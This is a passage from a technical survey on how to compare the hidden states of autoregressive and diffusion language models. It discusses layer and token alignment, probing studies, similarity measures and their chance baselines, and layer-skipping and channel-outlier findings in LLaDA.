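Some converted models drop the shift. Fu and colleagues tested this by converting Qwen2.5-1.5B with 50 billion tokens of training and averaging accuracy over six coding and mathematics benchmarks. Removing the shift raised the average from 18.10 to 19.29 with fully bidirectional attention, and from 37.69 to 38.41 with attention in blocks. They suggest that the shift makes the task harder at masked positions, because the model must use the same state to infer the missing token and predict the next one. *BlockVLA* (2026) found a similar difference in a model that outputs robot actions. After 40,000 training steps, it succeeded 95.8% of the time without the shift and 94.2% with it. These gains are small, but they show that a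 converted model can learn to make its predictions at a different position. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) proves, however, that a transformer with the shift can represent every masked diffusion model that one without it can.

### Tokenizers and layers

If two models have different tokenizers, as LLaDA and Llama 3 do, one may treat "unlocked" as a single token while the other splits it into "un" and "locked". The state before the word then predicts the whole word in one model and only its first part in the other. Masking only "locked" would also leave "un" visible as a clue. Using only words that are a single token in both models avoids both problems. For visible words, comparing the states at each word's last token is a reasonable alternative.

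The two models may also have different numbers of layers. Researchers commonly match layers by relative depth, pairing layer 16 of 32 with layer 14 of 28, for example. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, tested this idea on 24 autoregressive models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model, took the state at the last token, and found each text's ten nearest neighbours at every layer. They compared these neighbours between every layer of one model and every layer of another. In every pair of models, layers at similar relative depths shared more neighbours than other layers did.

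The match is only approximate. For one of their example texts, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B shared seven of the ten neighbours. Layer 10 is 31% of the way through Llama's 32 layers, while layer 20 is 48% of the way through Gemma's 42. Matching by relative depth would have missed this pair. It could also miss similar layers in LLaDA and Llama 3, even though the two models have the same number of layers, if diffusion training moves some of the processing earlier or later. Comparing all pairs of layers would reveal such a shift.

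Layer numbers can also be off by one. Software often returns the embeddings as the first hidden state, which is why some papers count 33 layers in LLaDA and 29 in Dream.

### Mask ratio and denoising step

The mask ratio strongly affects what a diffusion model's states contain. In *Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on machine-translated text to identify a masked token's lexical class from LLaDA's state at that position. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.830 with 10% of tokens masked, 0.611 with 50% and 0.244 with 90%. A small neural network scored higher at 90% (0.331), but its scores also fell as the mask ratio rose.

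An autoregressive model might appear to have little in common with LLaDA at a 90% mask ratio just because LLaDA has little context. Autoregressive states also have little context near the start of a text. In a 100-token text, the state that predicts token 11 depends on ten tokens, about as many as a diffusion model has at a 90% mask ratio.

The positions of the masks matter as well as their number. At the same masking ratio, a masked word may have visible neighbours or be in the middle of a long gap. Dream's training loss accounts for this by giving more weight to masked tokens with visible tokens nearby. *Subliminal Clocks* (Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) found that hidden states carry information about how much of the text is masked, so mixing ratios in one sample also causes a problem.

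During generation, the masks are no longer random. A sampler that keeps the most confident predictions fills the easy positions first, so mostly hard ones remain masked late in the process. The visible tokens are the model's own predictions, and some of them are wrong. A hidden state from step 64 of 128 is therefore not equivalent to one from a text with half its tokens masked at random. Two diffusion models can also have different positions masked at the same step, because LLaDA usually fills one block at a time and Dream fills positions anywhere in the answer.

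### When linguistic information becomes readable

Two probing studies show how the choice of step affects their results. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from one model's hidden states, so similar probe scores for two models are only indirect evidence that their states are alike.

*Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (Lu, 2026) masked 40% of the tokens in short Wikipedia passages and had LLaDA-8B-Base fill them in over 32 steps. In each of three runs, Lu trained linear probes on 1,000 passages and tested them on 200 others. The probes used final-layer states at the initially masked positions, and each probe was shared across all steps.

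| Property of the original token | Probe accuracy at the first step | At the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 57.9% | 60.2% |
| Broad category (entity, number, punctuation and so on) | 59.8% | 62.3% |
| Exact token | 13.4% | 15.5% |

Lu concludes that coarse properties are recoverable earlier and more reliably than exact words. The scores support "more reliably", with some reservations, but provide little evidence for "earlier". Nearly all the information the probes found was present at the first step, and the 2.3-point rise for part of speech is smaller than the variation between runs. The passages had about nine masked tokens each, so most of the 32 steps filled nothing unless the sampler masked tokens again after filling them.

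The low score for exact tokens also reflects the probe's limits more than the content of the states. The probe had to choose among 3,428 tokens on average, and a third of the test tokens never appeared in its training data. LLaDA's own output layer did much better from the same final-layer states. Its predictions that never changed after the first step were right about 62% of the time, and the least accurate group, which settled between steps 5 and 9, was right about 30% of the time. Lu therefore ranks the properties but does not interpret the size of the gap.

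Lu's other measurements do vary over time. Predictions for numbers settled after 3.4 steps on average, nouns after 4.1, and function words and punctuation after about 4.9. Lu also re-masked 20% of the filled tokens at different steps and let generation continue. Re-masking at the first step lowered final accuracy by about one point, while re-masking between steps 15 and 18 lowered it by about 11 points. Almost all of the loss from those middle steps was at the re-masked positions. Re-masking at step 2 lowered accuracy by only 3.1 points, but nearly all of that loss was at other positions. Early choices thus affect the rest of the text more, so states from late steps partly reflect which tokens the sampler happened to keep early on.

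### When correctness becomes readable

Chiu and Liu (2026), in *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, tested whether hidden states can be used to predict if an answer will be correct. They used the instruction-tuned versions of LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B on four tasks: 272 requests for data in JSON format, 1,319 GSM8K mathematics problems, 257 MBPP programming problems and 1,172 ARC science questions. A program counted as correct if it passed all the supplied tests.

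Each model generated answers in 128 steps. Chiu and Liu recorded states at seven of these steps, divided the answer into four regions and averaged the states in each. They trained a logistic regression probe for every combination of step, layer and region. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. With shuffled labels, the best probes scored between 0.53 and 0.58. For comparison, Chiu and Liu tried to predict the diffusion models' success from Qwen2.5-7B's state at the last token of the prompt.

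| Task | Qwen2.5, last prompt token | LLaDA, step 0 | LLaDA, best step | Dream, step 0 | Dream, best step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Mathematics | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Programming | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Science | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

The probes already perform well above chance at step 0, when the whole answer is still masked. A probe on Qwen2.5's state does about as well, although Qwen2.5 did not write the answers. Chiu and Liu conclude that the early signal mostly reflects the difficulty of the prompt. On the JSON task, they also generated five answers per prompt with different random seeds and used the probe at step 1 to pick the most promising, but this did not improve accuracy.

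The scores rise by 0.08 to 0.11 on mathematics, programming and science as the answer forms. Chiu and Liu describe the JSON scores as nearly flat, though LLaDA's best score there is 0.07 above its score at step 0. Answer length explains a little of the signal, because AUC fell by up to 0.09 when they matched correct and incorrect answers by length.

They also claim that this gain over time is unique to diffusion models, but their comparison cannot establish that. By the later steps, the diffusion states depend on most of the finished answer, whereas Qwen2.5's state is taken at the end of the prompt, before it has written any of its answer. Autoregressive models also write their answers over many forward passes, so a fairer test would probe Qwen2.5 after it had written a quarter, half and all of its answer. Chiu and Liu acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of diffusion from the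 effect of repeated refinement in general.

The most informative layer also depended on the step in one case, Dream on JSON, where it moved from layers 17–23 in the early steps to layers 4–7 from step 32 onwards. On the other tasks, Dream's best layer stayed in the middle and upper layers, as LLaDA's mostly did. The move on JSON may not be reliable, because JSON has few examples and Dream's scores on it fell the most when Chiu and Liu chose the layer and tested the probe on separate data.

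### Controls for a fair comparison

No published pairing removes every confound, but a comparison can measure how large each one is. These controls would do most of the work:

1. **Matched models.** Use models with the same tokenizer, training text and architecture, like those Prabhudesai and colleagues trained. Train each kind with at least two random seeds. If two autoregressive models with different seeds score only 0.8 against each other, a score of 0.8 between an autoregressive and a diffusion model is as good as one could expect.
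2. **The diffusion model against itself.** Compare its state at the first □ in "The key opened the □ door" with its state at the same position in "The key opened the □ □". Any difference comes from replacing "door" with a mask, since the weights are the same. A gap of similar size between the two kinds of model could then have the same cause.
3. **Two pairings on the same words.** Run a clean-text comparison and a future-masked one, and report them separately. Agreement in the middle layers under both would be much harder to explain by shared inputs or shared predictions alone.
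4. **The output position.** Check the model's code for the shift, then repeat the comparison one position to the left and to the right. If the final layers match best at an unexpected offset, the original pairing was probably wrong.
5. **Fixed mask patterns.** Keep the number and positions of the masks the same across texts of equal length, and repeat with several patterns. If a study has to pool different mask ratios, it should first subtract the average state at each ratio.
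6. **All pairs of layers.** Report the full grid, and say whether the layer count includes the embeddings and whether the last state comes before or after the final normalisation.
7. **The same text during generation.** Save the partly filled text from one diffusion model's run and give it to the other diffusion models in the study. For an autoregressive model, use the finished answer and take states at several points within it.

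## Measures of similarity and their baselines

Once a researcher has paired the hidden states, a similarity measure turns the pairs into a score. The common measures differ in which mismatches lower the score. Some also give high scores to unrelated states, so a score means little without a baseline from unrelated models.

Suppose $n$ inputs go through models A and B, and let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the models' states for input $i$. Stacking the states as rows gives matrices $X$ and $Y$, each with $n$ rows and as many columns as its model's width. The formulas below assume that each column has a mean of zero, which researchers ensure by subtracting the column's mean from each entry.

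### Cosine similarity

The simplest measure compares two vectors number by number:

$$\cos(x_i, y_i) = \frac{x_i \cdot y_i}{\|x_i\|\,\|y_i\|}.$$

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It suits comparisons between layers of one model, because every layer adds to the same running vector, so the 17th number in one layer corresponds to the 17th in the next. In two separately trained models, the 17th numbers need not correspond. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post by an independent researcher, describes two transformers with the same architecture and training tasks but different random seeds, whose states are related by what looks like a random rotation. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so two such models would look unrelated by this measure.

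Dream is an exception because it inherited its coordinates from Qwen2.5. Even when coordinates match, one very large channel can push cosine similarity towards 1, as happens in LLaDA.

### Measures that compare arrangements

Linear CKA, which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced, needs no shared coordinates:

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

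Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator equals $\sum_{i,j} (x_i \cdot x_j)(y_i \cdot y_j)$, so CKA is high when pairs of inputs with a large dot product in A also have a large dot product in B. Each dot product uses vectors from only one model, so the two models can have different widths.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of A's numbers and a weighted sum of B's that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is the average correlation across the pairs. The variant SVCCA first discards directions in which the states hardly vary. PWCCA, which Voita and colleagues used, gives more weight in the average to the sums that account for more of the states.

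Procrustes distance is the difference that remains after rotating or reflecting B's states to bring them as close as possible to A's. It equals $\min_Q \|X - YQ\|_F$, where $X$ and $Y$ are the states of A and B, and $Q$ is a rotation or reflection. A distance of 0 means a perfect match.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the $k$ inputs closest to each input. If $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the sets of neighbours of input $i$ in the two models,

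$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

Four inputs are enough to show how these measures differ. Let A's states be (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the corners of a square. One copy rotates them by 90 degrees, another triples each state's second number, and a third keeps only the first.

| Measure | Changes it ignores | Rotated | Second number tripled | First number only |
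|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, for each input | length of each vector | 0 | 1 | undefined |
| Linear CKA | rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | 1 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Mean canonical correlation | any invertible linear map | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance | rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | 0 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=2$ | anything that keeps the same neighbours | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

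(The Procrustes distances come from scaling both sets of states to the same overall size, and from adding a zero to the states that have only one number.)

For the rotated copy, $\|X^\top Y\|_F^2$ is 8 and both norms in the denominator are $\sqrt{8}$, so CKA is 1. For the copy with one number, the numerator is 4 and the denominator is $\sqrt{8} \times 2$, which gives 0.71. CCA gives this copy a perfect score because the remaining number still matches, even though half the information is gone.

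The theorem of Roeder and colleagues guarantees a linear match for models with identical predictions. CCA would detect this match, but CKA, Procrustes distance and neighbour overlap could all miss it.

Two models can also have perfect neighbour overlap but a CKA below 1 because their training objectives differ. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyses a small mathematical model of contrastive learning, which trains a network to place matching items close together. With enough data, two learners with different contrastive objectives put all distances in the same order, but one compresses the long distances, which lowers CKA. This compression does not seem to be the main difference between real models, however. In 136 pairs of a vision model and a language model, allowing a curved relationship between the two models' squared distances explained only about 0.1% more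 of the mismatch than a straight line did.

Researchers have also tested the measures on cases with a known answer. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) ran 24 measures through six tests, such as telling apart models trained on true and on randomised labels. Over all tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and 11th for graph networks. But it was poor at separating BERT film-review classifiers that relied on a planted shortcut from those that did not, scoring 0.38, where 1 is perfect separation. Three neighbour-based measures scored 0.64. The tests of this kind used only final-layer states from classifiers, so they are a limited guide to the middle layers of text generators.

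### Stitching

Stitching tests whether one model can use another's internal states. A researcher freezes models A and B, runs an input through the first layers of A, and trains a small map to convert the resulting states into inputs for the later layers of B. If B still predicts well, A's states contain what B's later layers need, in a form the map can translate.

Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *NinaXander*, stitched together two autoregressive models, the transformer Pythia and the recurrent network RWKV. They chose a favourable case, in which both models have the same tokenizer, width and number of layers. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions where guessing gets about 25% right, five layers of Pythia followed by 27 of RWKV got 62.2%, about the same as RWKV alone (61.8%) and a little below Pythia alone (65.3%).

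Linear CKA averaged 0.05 between layers with the same number, which suggests almost no similarity. But a linear map plus a constant, fitted on some tokens and tested on others, recovered about half the variance of the other model's states, so a low CKA does not rule out a useful linear relation. Preprocessing may explain part of this difference, because Kotama and colleagues computed CKA on raw states, where a few large directions can dominate, but fitted the maps to standardised states.

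When they paired tokens at random as a control, the trained converter predicted states less accurately than a constant average would. In a second control, the converter encoded and decoded a model's own states and recovered only about 70% of their variance, so the 56 to 59% it recovered across models was close to its practical limit.

Stitching can also succeed too easily. Kotama and colleagues cite Smith and colleagues, who successfully stitched together models trained for different tasks, and even models trained on images and on recordings of birdsong. They also cite Balogh and Jelasity, who found that a map trained on the task can give B states unlike any it normally produces, which makes distant layers look similar. Training the map to reproduce B's own states reduces this risk.

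Their results may also help explain why Gorbett and Jana's linear maps failed in the middle layers. Gorbett and Jana apparently sent the mapped states directly to the second model's output layer, skipping the layers in between. When Kotama and colleagues sent Pythia's own states after five layers straight to its output layer, accuracy on the science questions was 26.8%, close to guessing. A map between middle layers could therefore translate the states well and still fail this test.

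When a diffusion model is stitched into an autoregressive one and run on clean text, its state before a word may already contain information about that word, so the autoregressive layers could predict it correctly by copying. Masking that word and everything after it prevents this.

A related method exchanges only part of each state. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) describes learning a rotation for each model, swapping a shared subspace between them, and checking whether their behaviour changes as expected from the swapped information. The paper reports similar number-tracking representations in models trained on structurally different tasks. This method tests a narrower claim than a whole-state score, but it shows more clearly which information the models share.

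### What unrelated states score

Shuffling B's inputs, so that each state in A faces B's state for some other input, shows what a measure gives when there is no real correspondence. Shi and colleagues give the average CKA over all shuffles as

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{r_A\, r_B}}{n-1}, \qquad r_A = \frac{(\operatorname{tr} X^\top X)^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F^2}.$$

Here $r$ is the effective dimension, roughly the number of directions over which the states spread evenly. The square above has $r = 2$, so its average CKA with a shuffled copy of itself is 2/3. Of the 24 possible orders, eight give a CKA of 1 and sixteen give 0.5, so a perfect score on four inputs is not evidence of similarity.

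For neighbour overlap, the average is $k/(n-1)$ whatever the width. The table applies both formulas to random numbers that vary equally in every direction.

| Inputs | CKA, width 768 | CKA, width 4,096 | Neighbour overlap, $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.0098 |
| 10,000 | 0.071 | 0.29 | 0.0010 |
| 100,000 | 0.0076 | 0.039 | 0.0001 |

With about a thousand texts, two sets of random vectors as wide as LLaDA's states would have a CKA of 0.80. Real hidden states usually spread over fewer directions, so their chance scores are lower. But their effective dimension can change from layer to layer, so changes in raw CKA with depth may partly reflect changes in dimension. An unbiased version of CKA averages zero when the pairing of texts is shuffled, which removes most of this problem.

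CCA is unreliable when there are about as many columns as inputs. Linear combinations can then fit almost anything, so PWCCA approaches its maximum even for unrelated states.

More inputs lower the chance level for CKA and neighbour overlap, but they can also lower the measured overlap. With more texts, each text's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so the overlap depends on finer distinctions. When Shi and colleagues enlarged a set of captioned images from 256 to 16,384, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, but rose from about 2 to 14 times the chance level. Overlap hardly changed between copies of one language model trained from different seeds. Studies that use different numbers of texts should therefore keep the ratio of neighbours to texts, $k/n$, the same rather than $k$.

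Searching for the best match between layers raises scores too. LLaDA and Llama 3 have 32 layers each, which gives 1,024 pairs. The highest of 1,024 chance scores is well above a typical one. Deeper models have more pairs, which alone can make them look more similar.

### Permutation calibration and growth with model size

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both width and layer search with one procedure:

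1. Compute the score to be reported, such as the highest CKA over all pairs of layers.
2. Shuffle B's inputs, using the same shuffle at every layer, and compute that score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Take the 95th percentile of all these scores, including the original, as the threshold $\tau$.
4. If the original score $s$ is above $\tau$, report $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$. Otherwise report 0.

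Rescaling relative to the threshold lowers a raw CKA of 0.85 to 0.25 when the threshold is 0.80, but lowers a neighbour overlap of 0.20 only to about 0.19 when the threshold is 0.01.

They applied this to the claim that models become more alike as they become more capable, using 1,024 image–caption pairs and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. For each measure, they correlated the score with the language model's capability ranking.

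| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (as a similarity) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |

All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance by both CKA and neighbour overlap, but the increase in CKA similarity with capability largely disappeared. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

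In October 2026, Shi and colleagues replied that calibrating a maximum over layers can itself remove a trend. The layers with the highest effective dimension tend to set the threshold, and these need not be the layers that match best. Suppose a small model's best CKA is 0.60 with a threshold of 0.30, and a larger model's is 0.65 with a threshold of 0.45. The calibrated scores are 0.43 and 0.36, which reverses the order even though the larger model's best pair of layers may really be more similar.

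They found this effect in three of four families of language models. The correlation between size and the highest CKA fell from 0.68 to −0.85 for LLaMA-1, from 0.89 to −0.02 for BLOOMZ and from 0.88 to 0.18 for OpenLLaMA, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 for Pythia. When they instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four families. They conclude that convergence in overall geometry is still an open question.

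This is a good reason to doubt that calibration disproved the growth in CKA, but it does not show that CKA grew. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. Preprocessing mattered as much as calibration, and it affected neighbour overlap as well as CKA. The usual preprocessing clips extreme values before scaling each state to unit length. With it, the trends at the middle layer of BLOOMZ were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. Without the clipping, they were −1.00 and −0.92.

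The two papers also differ on unbiased CKA. Calibration erased the trend in unbiased CKA in Gröger and colleagues' data but changed it by at most 0.06 in the reply. Shi and colleagues' formula implies that, with 1,024 inputs, shuffled scores at a single pair of layers vary by only about 0.001, so it is hard to explain the loss of the trend in Gröger and colleagues' data as a correction for chance.

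For comparisons of autoregressive and diffusion models, the main lesson from the dispute is that searching for the best-matching layers can inflate the similarity score. A study can avoid this by searching all pairs of layers on one set of texts, then using new texts to measure the similarity of the pairs it found.

### Similar states in models that fail

A similarity score above chance still does not show that two models solve a task in the same way. *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* compares small transformers with recurrent networks (LSTMs and GRUs) on five synthetic tasks, including modular arithmetic and bracket matching, using eight random seeds per architecture. CKA between architectures was moderate even when all the models performed near chance, so the similarity could not come from a shared solution. The paper suggests that shared heuristics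 or the structure of the data caused it.

The study's comparison across seeds was more informative. On a bracket-matching task, a normalised index of convergence was 0.90 between the two recurrent architectures but 0.55 to 0.68 between transformers and recurrent networks. The transformers also performed much worse under the study's training setup, which may account for some of that gap.

The choice of inputs can also produce similarity. *Dogs aren't Cars* reports that the lowest-capacity models in a set of vision models had the highest CKA with one another. Using only pictures of dog breeds revealed disagreements that broad categories had hidden. Text has the same problem, because nearly any two language models will separate computer code from recipes. Sentences that differ in one word, such as "The key opened the old door" and "The key opened the old chest", would be a harder test.

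CKA also reveals little about which components produce a state. *Convergence Without Understanding* found that intervening on a single attention head changed up to 43–63% of answers in models whose heads each have their own keys and values, but up to 20% in models whose heads share them. CKA did not detect this difference. LLaDA and Llama 3 also differ in whether heads share keys and values, so even a high CKA between them would not show that similar heads perform similar functions.

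### Baselines for autoregressive and diffusion models

Shuffling the inputs gives the chance level of similarity only if the shuffle preserves the structure of the data. Gröger and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, and tokens from one text are not. If a study uses one state per token, it should shuffle whole texts of equal length, so that each token is still compared with a token at the same position. For a diffusion model, the texts should also have the same mask pattern. Otherwise two models that only represent position or the number of masks will score above the baseline.

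Untrained models show how much similarity comes from the input and the architecture. If "the" appears fifty times in a sample, each model starts all fifty from the same embedding, even with random weights, so they may form a cluster in both models. Shuffling positions destroys this match and lowers the baseline, which makes the shared cluster look learned. Comparing two untrained networks, one with causal and one with bidirectional attention, preserves the match and measures its contribution. This check is necessary because untrained models can score higher than trained ones. Another option is to shuffle only among positions with the same visible token, which tests whether the models represent context similarly, beyond the word itself.

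Each kind of model also needs its own ceiling, which is the similarity score between two models of that kind trained from different seeds. If two autoregressive models have a CKA of 0.9 and two diffusion models have a CKA of 0.6, a CKA of 0.6 between an autoregressive model and a diffusion model may reflect how much diffusion training varies from run to run. The comparisons between seeds must use the same texts, layers and preprocessing as the comparison between kinds.

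## Models trained from scratch on each objective

Most of what researchers know about the hidden states of native diffusion models comes from LLaDA-8B, because few others of its size exist. LLaDA's early layers change its hidden states less than the early layers of autoregressive models do, and LLaDA still works with several layers missing. A single very large value in its hidden states exaggerates the difference between early layers but does not explain all of it. A weaker version of the pattern also appears between two small models with the same architecture and training text but different objectives, which is the best evidence so far that the diffusion objective has an effect of its own.

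All of these results come from studying one model at a time. Nobody seems to have published a similarity score between the hidden states of a native diffusion model and those of an autoregressive one.

### Adjacent layers and adjacent tokens

In *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) measured how much each layer changes the hidden states in LLaDA, Qwen2.5-7B and Dream-7B. At each token position, they computed the cosine similarity between the state after one layer and the state after the next, then averaged over tokens and prompts. For the diffusion models, they repeated this at several denoising steps. A value near 1 means the later layer barely changed the direction of the hidden state.

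In LLaDA, the similarity stays above 0.95 from layer 1 to layer 13, then becomes more uneven and is lowest in layers 24 to 31. Qwen2.5 has no such plateau, and its less similar layers appear as early as layers 2 to 6 and continue to the end. LLaDA's curve changes little across denoising steps, so it depends little on how many tokens are still masked.

Dream's curve is close to Qwen2.5's, even after 580 billion tokens of diffusion training. Goel and colleagues conclude that a model's starting weights have a lasting influence on how it uses its layers.

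Goel and colleagues also compared the states of neighbouring tokens within each layer. In LLaDA's first 16 layers, adjacent states have a cosine similarity above 0.9, and they differ more only in later layers. In Qwen2.5 and Dream, adjacent states differ more at every depth. Goel and colleagues interpret this to mean that LLaDA's early states are global, combining information from the whole text, while autoregressive states are local and mostly reflect the latest tokens, a tendency they call recency bias.

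Two neighbouring states may be similar because both summarise the whole text or because both contain a large component unrelated to it, so their similarity alone does not show that they summarise the text. Changing a distant word and measuring how far the state moves would test recency bias more directly.

### Skipping layers

A high cosine similarity suggests that a layer does little, but a small change to a vector can still matter. Goel and colleagues therefore removed layers and measured how well the models performed without them. They chose the layers as follows:

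1. Rank all layers by the cosine similarity between their input and their output.
2. Go down the ranking and select layers, passing over any layer next to one already selected.
3. During generation, pass the hidden states around the selected layers unchanged.

The table shows the share of its original score that each model kept. MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems like GSM8K, and HumanEval is a set of programming problems like MBPP.

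| Task | Layers skipped | LLaDA-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Instruct | Dream-Base | Dream-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2 | 95% | 82% | 101% | 91% |
| GSM8K | 4 | 94% | 42% | 68% | 18% |
| GSM8K | 6 | 94% | 6% | 22% | 4% |
| MATH-500 | 6 | 97% | 5% | 25% | 0% |
| HumanEval | 6 | 83% | 3% | 8% | 0% |
| MBPP | 6 | 93% | 5% | 14% | 12% |

Qwen2.5 has 28 layers and LLaDA has 32, so six layers are a larger share of Qwen2.5, but this explains little of the gap. With a quarter of its layers missing (eight), LLaDA kept between 60% and 94% of its score, depending on the task, while Qwen2.5 kept at most 5% with the same share missing (seven).

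The choice of layers mattered too. When Goel and colleagues skipped six random layers in LLaDA, it kept 77% of its GSM8K score and 36% of its HumanEval score, so the similarity ranking does find layers that LLaDA can do without. The layers it picks are mostly in the first 40 to 60% of the network. Skipping the eight most similar layers without the rule against skipping neighbouring layers lowered the share kept on GSM8K from 94% to 40%. LLaDA was also less robust to skipping when it used dual cache, a method that speeds up generation by reusing stored attention data, and kept 68% of its GSM8K score with six layers skipped.

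The results for Dream are harder to interpret. Goel and colleagues suggest that diffusion training partly reorganised Qwen2.5's layers, because Dream-Base kept more of its score than Qwen2.5-Instruct when four or six layers were skipped. But with four layers skipped, Dream-Instruct did worse than Qwen2.5-Instruct on all four tasks. The natural comparison for Dream-Base is the base version of Qwen2.5, which is missing from the results table. Some scores are also noisy. On MBPP, Dream-Base kept 48% of its score with two layers skipped and 91% with three.

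Goel and colleagues attribute LLaDA's robustness to the diffusion objective. They show that LLaDA differs from Qwen2.5, but the two models also have different training text, tokenizers and numbers of layers.

### One channel that dominates LLaDA's states

Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026), in *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, found a reason to distrust the cosine scores. Channel 3848, one of the 4,096 numbers (channels) in each of LLaDA's hidden states, is far larger than the rest, up to five times as large as the next largest. This is true at every position in the text, from the early layers to around the middle of the network, and the channel's size barely changes between denoising steps.

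Such a channel can hide almost any change in the others. Suppose a hidden state is (100, 1, 0) after one layer and (100, 0, 1) after the next. The cosine similarity is

$$\frac{100 \cdot 100 + 1 \cdot 0 + 0 \cdot 1}{\sqrt{10001}\,\sqrt{10001}} = \frac{10000}{10001} \approx 0.9999.$$

Without the first channel, the states are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine similarity is 0. The second layer replaced everything except the constant in the first channel, but including that channel in the score makes it look as if the layer did nothing.

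The same two vectors could be the states of neighbouring tokens in one layer. Channel 3848 is large at every position, so it would also raise the similarity between adjacent tokens, which Goel and colleagues interpret as a sign of global representations. They did not repeat their measurements without this channel.

Conzelmann and colleagues compared LLaDA with Llama 3.1 8B, which has a nearly identical architecture. They ran 128 web texts of 2,048 tokens each through both models and computed the cosine similarity between every pair of layers. For LLaDA, they masked a random share of each text, but leaving the texts unmasked gave almost the same results. LLaDA's early layers were nearly identical to one another, even when more than 15 layers apart. In Llama, the early layers were distinct and the later ones more alike.

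Setting channel 3848 to zero in the similarity calculation removed much of the similarity between LLaDA's layers, but they remained more alike than Llama's. Removing Llama's largest channel made almost no difference. Dream's pattern was again nearly the same as Qwen2.5's.

LLaDA depends on the channel even though it looks like a constant. When Conzelmann and colleagues removed it from the model itself, accuracy on a small subset of GSM8K fell from 83% to 0%, and LLaDA answered a question about buying glasses by repeating the word "buy". Removing Llama's largest channel lowered its accuracy from 83% to 79%. LLaDA's dependence on the channel is compatible with the layer-skipping results, because skipping a layer passes on the whole vector, including channel 3848.

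### Overtraining as an explanation

In autoregressive models, researchers often explain similar late layers by undertraining: the layers learned little, so they change little. Conzelmann and colleagues argue that LLaDA's early layers have the opposite problem. Their evidence comes from the weights. For each weight matrix $W$, they computed the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$, which show how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. With the eigenvalues sorted from largest to smallest, the Hill estimator is

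$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln(\lambda_i / \lambda_{k+1})}.$$

The value of $\alpha$ is low when a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest. With $k=2$, it is about 1.3 if the three largest eigenvalues are 100, 10 and 1, and about 2.8 if they are 2, 1.5 and 1. Conzelmann and colleagues use a theory in which lower values indicate stronger learning, and a layer whose value is far below the others' is overtrained.

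LLaDA's early layers have very low values, while Llama's values are much more even across layers. This fits the idea that training concentrated on a few directions in LLaDA's early layers. But the link between eigenvalues and overtraining comes from the theory. A more direct test would be to measure whether channel 3848 grows during training as the other channels become redundant.

### Compressing LLaDA and Llama

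Conzelmann and colleagues also tested whether the difference between the models matters in practice. Compression tests are useful here because they do not rely on cosine similarity.

In the first test, Conzelmann and colleagues used GPTQ to store the weights with fewer bits. With 3 bits per weight, LLaDA's GSM8K accuracy fell by 1.8% and Llama's by 64.7%. LLaDA's small drop is surprising because the model depends so heavily on one channel, and large outliers usually make compression harder. They point out that LLaDA has fewer outliers apart from channel 3848.

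In the second test, they used a method called Wanda to set a share of the weights to zero. Wanda takes the size of the activations into account, so it protects the weights connected to channel 3848. They varied how the zeros were spread over the layers. At an average of 50%, one schedule sets 58% of the weights to zero in the first layer, and the share falls linearly to 42% in the last. The reverse schedule rises from 42% to 58%.

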